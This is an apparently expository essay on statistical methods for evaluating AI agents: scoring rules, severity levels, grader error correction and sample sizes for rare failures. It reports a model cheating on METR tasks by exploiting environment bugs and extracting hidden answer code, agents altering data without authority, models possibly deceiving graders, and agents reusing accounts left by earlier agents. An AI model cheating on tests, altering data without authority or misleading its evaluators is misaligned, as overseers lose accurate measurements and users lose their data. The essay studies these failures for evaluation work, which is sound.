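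GPT-5.6 Sol made these verdicts difficult because it often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

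| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) said its error bars were usually about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. The scoring rule therefore affected the result much more than chance usually does. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

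Suppose a model attempts a 12-hour task 20 times. It solves the task honestly in 6 runs, fails honestly in 6 and cheats in 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

The 30% is the share of runs in which the model solved the task within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly in some of the 8 runs where it cheated if cheating had been impossible. The 70% counts every pass, including those obtained by cheating, so it partly measures how easy the tests are to fool. The 50% estimates the model's honest ability only if the model would have solved the task honestly just as often in the runs where it cheated. That is doubtful, since a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several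 informative long tasks, which helps explain why its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard rule predates this test, so it determines the headline figure and keeps that figure comparable with those for earlier models. Without such a rule, someone could choose 270 hours to make the model look dangerous or 11.3 hours to make it look ordinary.

But the rule could not make the measurement reliable. It applies only to the cheating that METR detected, so if METR missed some, 11.3 hours overstates the model's honest success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different wording might have produced a different figure under the same rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art,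 relying instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

More preparation might have helped. An evaluator can use pilot runs to look for exploitable bugs, then fix the tasks before starting the main evaluation. The plan can also require all three calculations and name one in advance as the headline result.

For the coding agent, discarding rule-breaking runs would be a worse mistake, because those runs are the most likely to contain an unauthorised alteration.

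### Actual and potential harm

Legal and policy definitions offer two starting points for a severity rule, the harm that occurred (the OECD's "incident") and the harm that could plausibly have followed (its "hazard"). The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the same kinds of harm for both. These are harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and other legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Near misses are classed as hazards. A serious incident involves a death or other serious harm, such as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The definition has no numerical threshold for "serious", and Perset and Aranda expect jurisdictions to draw the line differently.

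Whether graders score actual or potential harm can change the result considerably. For example, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rates the case 2 to 3 on a five-level scale for the harm that occurred, and 4 to 5 for the harm that was possible if someone had exploited the leak.

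Neither approach works unchanged in an evaluation. The coding agent works on a copy of the production database, so no customer loses anything even if the agent deletes everything, and a rule based on actual harm would give it a perfect record. A rule based on potential harm could count almost any run as harmful, since an agent with write access could plausibly damage something. The evaluator can avoid both problems by scoring what happened to the copy as if it had been the live database.

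The law offers few thresholds that a severity rule could adopt. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", although Gomez and colleagues note a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. The Act's definition includes "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no measurable standard for what is serious. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, sets precise thresholds that few incidents would reach: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, even without confirmed harm.

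Gomez and colleagues prefer the graduated thresholds in the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. A grader can use records to check whether thresholds like these were met.

### A test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues also tested whether written criteria would pick out the incidents they are meant to catch, based on regulation as it stood in April 2026. They drew up a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls in an excluded domain, such as the military. Some cases, such as theft of model weights or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then escalate immediately. For the rest, the assessor considers whether the incident belongs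 to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether it was a revealing near miss.

The team applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents, then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the classification would change. The flowchart classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked best for single, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well for harms that build up from many small cases.

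The study reports no agreement figures, because the team did not have separate assessors classify the same incidents. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might resolve the judgement calls differently. The team also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which classifications were correct, so the test is better at finding gaps in them than at showing that the criteria are reliable.

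Two of the five escalations show how assessors could disagree. One concerned sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, and the other concerned psychological harm to chatbot users. Gomez and colleagues assessed the small cases together and say that both escalations then met the severity criterion, which requires Level 4. But they also say that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the scale has no way to combine several scores of 3. An assessor who followed the written scale strictly might not have escalated either one.

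Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest defining measurable proxies for hard-to-apply thresholds before incidents occur. This is fairly easy in a planned evaluation because the evaluator controls the environment and can record whatever the proxies require.

### The coding agent's severity rule

After each run of the coding agent, ordinary code can compare the database with its state before the run. A second script then tries to restore the original data from backups and records how long this takes. With invented thresholds, the levels could look like this:

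| Level | Test | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data changed without authority, and the script restores all of it within an hour | The agent overwrites one phone number | The agent's command matches no records, so nothing changes |
| 2 | The script restores all the data but needs more than an hour | Restoring a deleted table takes 61 minutes | Restoring it takes 59 minutes (Level 1) |
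| 3 | The script cannot restore all the data | The agent deletes a table and every backup of it | One backup survives, and restoring from it takes three hours (Level 2) |

Each level comes with examples that fall just outside it, because graders disagree mostly about borderline cases and an example settles those faster than a definition. The level depends on the total damage by the end of the run, so a hundred small changes can add up to Level 2 even if each would be Level 1 by itself.

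Blocked attempts have their own code in the log and do not count as events. Near misses, in which something other than a safeguard prevents the change, also need a code. For instance, the database may accept a deletion but cancel it because the connection drops before the change becomes permanent. This is not an event because no data changed. The evaluator reports near misses separately, since the deletion would have gone through on a more stable connection.

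Some runs are invalid because the test went wrong, for example because the database copy never started or another model answered. The rule has to define invalid runs by causes that the agent could not have influenced, and whoever applies it should not know whether the run contained an alteration. Suppose the agent alters data in 14 of 10,000 runs, and in 7 of these the damage also crashes the test software. If the evaluator discards the crashed runs as invalid, the measured rate falls from 0.14% to 0.07%, so runs that the agent crashed have to stay in the results. When logs are lost, the evaluator can report lower and upper limits on the rate instead of guessing what the logs contained. With 14 known alterations and 20 lost logs in 10,000 runs, the rate is between 0.14% and 0.34%.

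The comparison script shows whether data changed but not whether the agent had authority to change it, so two graders should decide that independently. A customer who writes "clean up the old accounts", for example, may or may not have authorised their deletion. If the graders disagree, a third person from outside the development team decides from the log and the written rule, without knowing which model or safeguards were in use. A case the rule does not cover counts as an event in the headline rate, and the evaluator also reports the rate without it. The evaluator has to report any change to the rule after the evaluation starts as a departure from the plan.

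The developer should not make the final decision in disputes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agreement between graders

A pilot can show whether different people apply the rule the same way. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters sorted about a fifth of 156 production incidents by cause, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. In a later check on 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

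Graders may agree more easily on causes than on severity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators judged comments from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Part of this gap arises because significance had three possible answers and correctness had only two. Still, an evaluator should not assume that graders who agree on whether data changed will also agree on how much the change matters.

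The usual agreement statistics can mislead when events are rare. Suppose two graders read the same 10,000 runs of the coding agent and each flags 50, but only 25 runs are flagged by both. They agree on 9,950 runs, or 99.5%, even though each flags only half of the runs the other does. A grader who never flagged anything would also agree with either of them 99.5% of the time.

Kappa is about 0.50 for the two graders and exactly 0 for a comparison with the grader who never flags. However, it can also fall close to zero when graders agree on nearly everything, because almost all cases belong to one class. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track AI harms, found this in its own data and also reported Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed to stay stable in such cases. For the coding agent, AC1 would be 0.99, even though half of the runs each grader flagged were not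 flagged by the other. The evaluator should therefore publish the counts: 25 runs flagged by both graders, 25 by each one alone, and 9,925 by neither. The counts must be recorded before the graders discuss their differences, as Jiao and colleagues did when they checked a random 150 of their 1,331 incidents.

### Correcting for grader error

Even graders who agree can both be wrong. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without an event that it leaves unflagged. The flags include real events that the grader caught and harmless runs that it mistook for events:

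observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The estimator works equally well for human graders, who also miss events and raise false alarms.

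Suppose a grader flags 0.5% of the coding agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.6%. The true rate is then (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.796, or about 0.13%. In 100,000 runs, there would be about 126 unauthorised alterations. The grader would flag about 100 of them and miss about 26. It would also flag 0.4% of the harmless runs, or about 400. About four out of five flags would therefore be false, and the raw rate would be about four times the true rate, even though the grader classifies about 99.6% of all runs correctly.

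The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | True rate, if 0.5% of runs are flagged and sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | Below zero, which is impossible |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 0.50% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.6%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.13% to 0.17%.

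An evaluator rarely knows a grader's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point. If people check 1,000 harmless runs and find that the grader wrongly flagged 4 of them, the best estimate of specificity is 99.6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 99.0% to 99.8%. The true rate of alterations could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.43%. Running the agent more times would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the grader's specificity.

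A well-known mistake of this kind occurred in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County in California for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for who had taken part, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. They had estimated the test's false-positive rate from 401 samples known to be negative, of which 2 tested positive. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as about 1.8%, enough to produce all 50 positives. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) accounts for this uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the share of residents infected, so the data were not strong evidence of widespread infection.

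In a more extreme example, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an HIV survey using a specificity estimated from only 32 people without the virus. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

A grader's error rates may also change with the model it grades. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on a different set of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition on exam questions answered by two models. When Mistral Large graded the biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the denominator of the formula) was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other made the better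 model look worse, with apparent confidence.

Fiedler recommends checking this denominator before trusting a correction. A value near zero means the correction is unreliable, but a high value doesn't guarantee a reliable correction when events are rare. In the coding agent's example, the denominator is 0.80, yet the corrected rate is very uncertain because true and false flags each make up a small fraction of the runs.

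The correction fails completely if the grader never reports the event, because the formula then has no flags to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The model grader detected many of the problems, but its scoring sheet covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The final check did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

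Ordering without a clear confirmation is much like altering data without authority, so the coding agent's grader could fail in the same way. The scoring sheet needs to include the severity rule's categories. Before the first real run, the evaluator should plant an obvious alteration and check that the final count includes it.

### The blind validation sample

To estimate a grader's errors, people regrade a sample of runs without knowing the original verdict, because a reviewer who knows that a run was flagged may look harder for a reason to agree. The reviewers also should not know the model version or whether safeguards were on.

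When failures are rare, reviewing a simple random sample is wasteful because nearly all the runs in it will be harmless. Suppose the grader has flagged 50 of the coding agent's 10,000 runs. Reviewers can check all 50, mixed with unflagged runs so that they can't tell which were flagged. If they confirm 10 failures, the confirmed rate is 0.10%. This check removes the false flags, so the evaluator no longer needs to estimate the grader's specificity.

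The reviewers also need to estimate how many alterations the grader missed. If they check 1,000 of the 9,950 unflagged runs and find none, the grader could still have missed up to 28 at 95% confidence, nearly three times as many as they confirmed. The comparison script can lower this limit, because a run in which no data changed cannot contain an alteration. If data changed in 3,000 runs, almost all with permission, the reviewers only need to sample from the 2,950 of these that the grader did not flag. If they checked 1,000 of them and found no alterations, the limit would fall to 7. If they checked all 2,950, the only alterations still missed would be those the reviewers themselves overlooked.

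If that is too expensive, the evaluator can plant runs with known alterations to estimate the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches 160 of 200 planted runs, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.10% by 80% gives an estimated true rate of about 0.13%. The sensitivity interval gives a range of about 0.12% to 0.14%, which doesn't account for chance in the 10 confirmed events. This assumes that the planted alterations are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the agent's real alterations were mostly single records changed in the middle of authorised work, planting runs with deleted tables would overestimate the grader's sensitivity. The evaluator excludes the planted runs when calculating the agent's own rate.

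Human reviewers need checking too, although Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. In one batch studied by Zhang and colleagues, a human-led review raised 147 suspected problems, of which a second, sceptical check confirmed only 85. The evaluator can test both the reviewers and the grader on planted runs, where the right answer is known. The evaluator should repeat this validation for each model version and each set of safeguards, because a new model may explain its actions more persuasively and deceive a grader that caught the old one.

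## Deciding how many tasks and runs are needed

An evaluator learns little from running the coding agent 100 times without seeing an unauthorised alteration, because an agent that makes one in 1 run out of 50 would still have about a 13% chance of making none in 100 runs. The number of runs needed depends on the highest failure rate that somebody is prepared to tolerate, so the evaluator has to specify that rate in the plan before choosing a sample size.

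### The highest tolerable rate

Several industries already use such limits, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

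Multiplying a failure limit by exposure shows how much risk it allows. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a limit of one in a billion amounts to a chance of about 10% that at least one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The coding agent's operator can work backwards from the number of failures it could cope with to a tolerable rate. If it expects a million runs a year, that rate is 0.1% if it could cope with 1,000 alterations a year, or 0.01% if it could cope with only 100. It will probably tolerate far fewer unrecoverable losses (Level 3 in the severity rule) than overwritten phone numbers, so each severity level needs its own limit.

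Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits. Where no regulator has done so, the operator should at least agree the rate with its customers, since they would lose the data. Setting the rate before the results arrive prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Unreliable estimates are a bigger concern for bioweapons than for an event that a script can detect in a database.

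### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each has a probability p of containing an alteration. The probability of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean runs that the evaluator needs:

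| Highest tolerable rate | Clean runs needed | Alterations in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

As the last column shows, a few hundred clean runs provide little reassurance. An agent with a true rate of 0.01% would pass a test of 598 runs 94% of the time, and would then cause about 100 alterations in its first million runs for customers.

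The 95% means that if the true failure rate is at or above the limit, at most 5% of such tests will come out clean. It is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what we knew about the agent beforehand. A higher confidence level requires more runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which applies the same formula to recipes for fine-tuning models, calls for 459 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1% at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, 299 would be enough.

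Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, by calculating how likely a test with no failures is under each. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, that result is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so someone who was undecided between the two rates should still be nearly undecided. The same result is only 7% as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate.

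For rarer harms, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. Suppose an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If a failure rate is below about 0.0014%, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as large. Allowing ten times as many trials lowers this threshold only to about 0.00014%. Kaur concludes that people should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and look for other kinds of evidence.

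A more discriminating test can provide more evidence per attempt. Kaur imagines a red-teaming method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt with this method provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. However, both percentages are invented, and measuring them would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

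Demanding a perfect record also has a cost, because good agents will often fail. An agent that alters data in 0.05% of runs is twice as safe as a 0.1% limit requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 clean runs. The evaluator can allow a few failures in exchange for more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
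|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 98% |

In each row, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. The evaluator has to choose a row in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the agent passes would raise that chance above 5%. An observed rate below the limit also doesn't establish that the true rate is below it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* gives the example of three failures in 59 runs, an observed rate of 5%. At 90% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

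### Repeats of the same task

So far every run has counted as independent evidence. Suppose the evaluator has only 100 tasks and runs each one 30 times. The resulting 3,000 runs would be enough for a limit of 0.1% if they were independent. But if a task gives the agent no reason to access the customer table, the 30th run of that task adds little evidence beyond the first.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results of repeated runs of the same task are. At ρ = 0, two runs of the same task are as independent as runs of different tasks, and at ρ = 1, every run of a task has the same result. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second run of a task fails if the first one did.

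To see what the correlation costs, let each run have variance σ². The total number of failures in m independent runs has variance mσ². If the runs belong to one task, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance rises to mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing this by mσ² gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 3,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 3,000 / 9.7 = 309 independent ones, and if all of them show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.1%. Further repeats hardly help, because 100 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 100 / 0.3 = 333 independent runs, however often the evaluator runs them.

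The danger can be calculated exactly for the earlier example of concentrated risk, in which 1% of tasks each carried a 12% chance of an alteration per run and the rest carried none. If the evaluator draws 3,000 different tasks and runs each once, this agent has a 3% chance of a clean record. If the evaluator draws 100 tasks and runs each 30 times, the chance is 37%, because the sample often contains no risky tasks.

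If none of the 3,000 runs contains an alteration, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, because they are consistent with any value. The evaluator has to estimate ρ beforehand from pilot runs or from something more common than alterations, such as blocked attempts. The cautious alternative is to set ρ to 1 and count each task once, so 100 tasks without an alteration support an upper limit of about 3%.

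Resampling, the usual way of handling groups of related runs, also does not work when no run has failed. *ZeroGate* (2026), a study of software that decides which actions an agent may take, calculates its intervals for response times by resampling whole groups of trials. If an evaluator did this with a record containing no failures, every resample would also contain none, and the interval would run from zero to zero. *ZeroGate* also cautions that no interval turns a related set of hand-written test cases into an independent sample of real attacks.

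Counting tool calls instead of runs doesn't provide more evidence either. At about 14 calls per run, 598 runs contain some 8,300 calls, but the tolerable failure rate per call is also 14 times lower than the rate per run. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, adds that related actions within a run are not independent trials.

### New tasks or more repeats

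With ρ = 0.3, the same 3,000 runs can be worth very different amounts:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Worth in independent runs | Upper limit if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,875 | 0.16% |
| 300 | 10 | 811 | 0.37% |
| 100 | 30 | 309 | 0.96% |
| 30 | 100 | 98 | 3.0% |

If new tasks cost nothing, the evaluator would never repeat one to lower the limit. In practice, somebody has to rebuild the customer's files, tables and permissions for every task, while another run only costs computing time. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many people to interview in each village, and their formula for the best number of runs per task is

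m = √(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

where C is the cost of preparing a task divided by the cost of one run. With ρ = 0.3, the answer is about 3 runs per task if a task costs as much as 4 runs, 7 if it costs as much as 20, and 15 if it costs as much as 100.

Published agent benchmarks tend to use few repeats, but also few tasks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) runs each task three times and reports that a model's violation rate is still uncertain by several percentage points, so it sorts models into tiers and doesn't claim to separate those within a tier. Tiers are a sensible way to compare models, but an operator with a violation rate limit of 0.1% needs intervals many times narrower.

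For the coding agent, suppose that preparing a task uses as much of the budget as four runs. The evaluator then plans three runs of each task, which also helps to distinguish concentrated risk from uniform risk. With a design effect of 1.6, showing a rate below 0.1% while allowing two failures requires about 6,290 × 1.6 = 10,060 runs, or about 3,360 tasks. These numbers are approximate because failures tend to cluster within tasks, so two may come from a single bad task. Before fixing the numbers, the evaluator should simulate the plan under several distributions of risk across tasks.

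The evaluator also has to divide the tasks among the strata. Drawing them in proportion to real use keeps the overall limit as low as possible. If the evaluator instead divided 2,995 independent runs equally among the four strata, only 749 would involve ordinary tasks, which make up 94% of the agent's work. If no run failed, the upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary tasks would be 0.4%, and the overall limit would rise from 0.1% to about 0.38%. But a proportional draw of 3,360 tasks includes only 34 whose tests run against the production database, too few to estimate that stratum's failure rate precisely. An operator who wants a separate limit for that stratum needs extra tasks from it.

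### The limits for software and self-driving cars

Safety engineers faced similarly large testing requirements long before anyone tested language models. An engineer who relied only on failure-free operation to show that aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours would need about 3 billion hours of it, or 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini show that fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. But the total testing time rose from 22 times the estimate at that point to 70 times, so each improvement took proportionally longer than the last. This happens because engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the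 faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and it seems that only another long period without failure can give confidence that it hasn't. An updated checkpoint of the coding agent could likewise have new faults, so the old version's clean runs don't automatically count towards the new one's limit.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They concluded that combining all the evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough. Engineers still face this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very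 high reliability that way.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars running day and night about 12.5 years.

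Estimating the rate takes much more driving than putting a limit on it. An estimate within 20% of the true value would require observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars. Injuries are common enough for a few million miles to be informative. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock call for other methods of demonstrating safety and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in.

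In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, replied by asking why the fleet should have only 100 cars. The contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads would no longer be a test before release.

The reply works better for the coding agent, because an evaluator can run many copies at once without endangering anyone. At ten minutes each, 29,956 runs would take 208 days one after another, but about five hours on 1,000 machines. Independent tasks are the scarce resource. A precise estimate still requires many runs, even for software, since observing 96 alterations at a rate of 0.01% would take 960,000 runs.

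### Prior evidence and component tests

Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much test driving adds to what engineers could already claim about its safety.

Suppose an engineer who has studied the coding agent's permissions is 99% sure that the rate at which it alters data is at most 0.01%, but has no idea how high the rate would be otherwise. In the worst case, the agent always alters data if the engineer is wrong, so the chance of an alteration on the next run is about 1%. 598 clean runs rule out that possibility, and the worst-case chance for the next run falls to about 0.011%. Without the engineer's judgement, the same runs support only a limit of 0.5%.

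However, the runs have hardly tested the judgement, because an agent with a rate of 0.02% would pass them 89% of the time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that much of the uncertainty in such claims comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will continue to play an important part. It is hard to see what would justify being 99% sure of anything about a language model's inclinations. Its surroundings provide better prior evidence. For example, if the agent's password only lets it read the database, an engineer can verify that without any runs.

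Component tests replace judgement with separate measurements of the parts, in this case how often the agent attempts a forbidden command and how often the database fails to reject one. Suppose the agent makes at most one such attempt per run. The evaluator does 150 runs and sees no attempts, then sends the database 150 forbidden commands and sees it reject them all. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the combined rate is below 0.01%. Establishing the same limit by testing the agent and database together would take 29,956 runs without a failure.

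But the agent may attempt exactly the commands that the database fails to block, for instance because it has searched for a gap. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo that does not assume independence. For two parts that both have to fail, the bound uses the total number of clean tests, so the limit here is 3/300, or 1%. That is no better than the limit from 300 ordinary runs, and a hundred times the figure with independence. An evaluator who multiplies the two rates is assuming independence, which neither set of tests has examined.

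### Ten failures at each of four milestones

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* is mainly about tests of dangerous capabilities, where it is good if the agent fails. An agent will rarely complete a long task such as setting up its own infrastructure, so evaluators divide the task into milestones. They set up the situation the agent would face at the start of each milestone and let it try several times from there.

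Phuong and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2024, tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

The first step is to rule out, at 97.5% confidence, any set of success rates that would produce 40 failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the milestones are equally hard. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 then gives p = 8.8% for each milestone, so the highest plausible chance of passing all four is 0.088^4, which is about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,600.

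How quickly the risk then grows depends on what a failure erases. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a streak can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, and so on up to the last, which makes B − 3 possible places. The chance of completion is therefore at most

(B − 3) × p⁴

This stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, so the 40 failures are enough for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overestimates the risk, because a streak can begin only at the start of the task and failed tries use up attempts. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185 attempts.

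If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. With p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same 40 failures are enough for only 10 attempts. Over 169 attempts, completion would be almost certain at these success rates. A halfway checkpoint that saves the first two milestones, but not progress within each half, would allow 20 attempts by a similar calculation.

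The gap widens with the number of attempts. To keep the risk of completing four milestones below 0.01% over a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if progress is always lost, but about 16 million if it is always kept. The evaluator therefore has to find out what progress survives a failure. This is easy to get wrong. In AISI's July incident, one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

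Nothing in the test checks the assumptions behind these numbers:

- There is no other route to the goal, the agent cannot skip a milestone, and a failure erases exactly what the model says it erases.
- Success rates from the prepared situations are at least as high as those in deployment. Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.
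- This holds after every possible history, so the agent must not learn from its failures, and its successes must not share a hidden cause.

The estimate would be furthest off if success at every milestone depended on the same hidden cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent happens to find an approach that works at every milestone, and that in the rest it always fails. Separate tests of each milestone would still show a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would complete all four milestones within its first four attempts in 8.8% of campaigns, instead of 0.006%.

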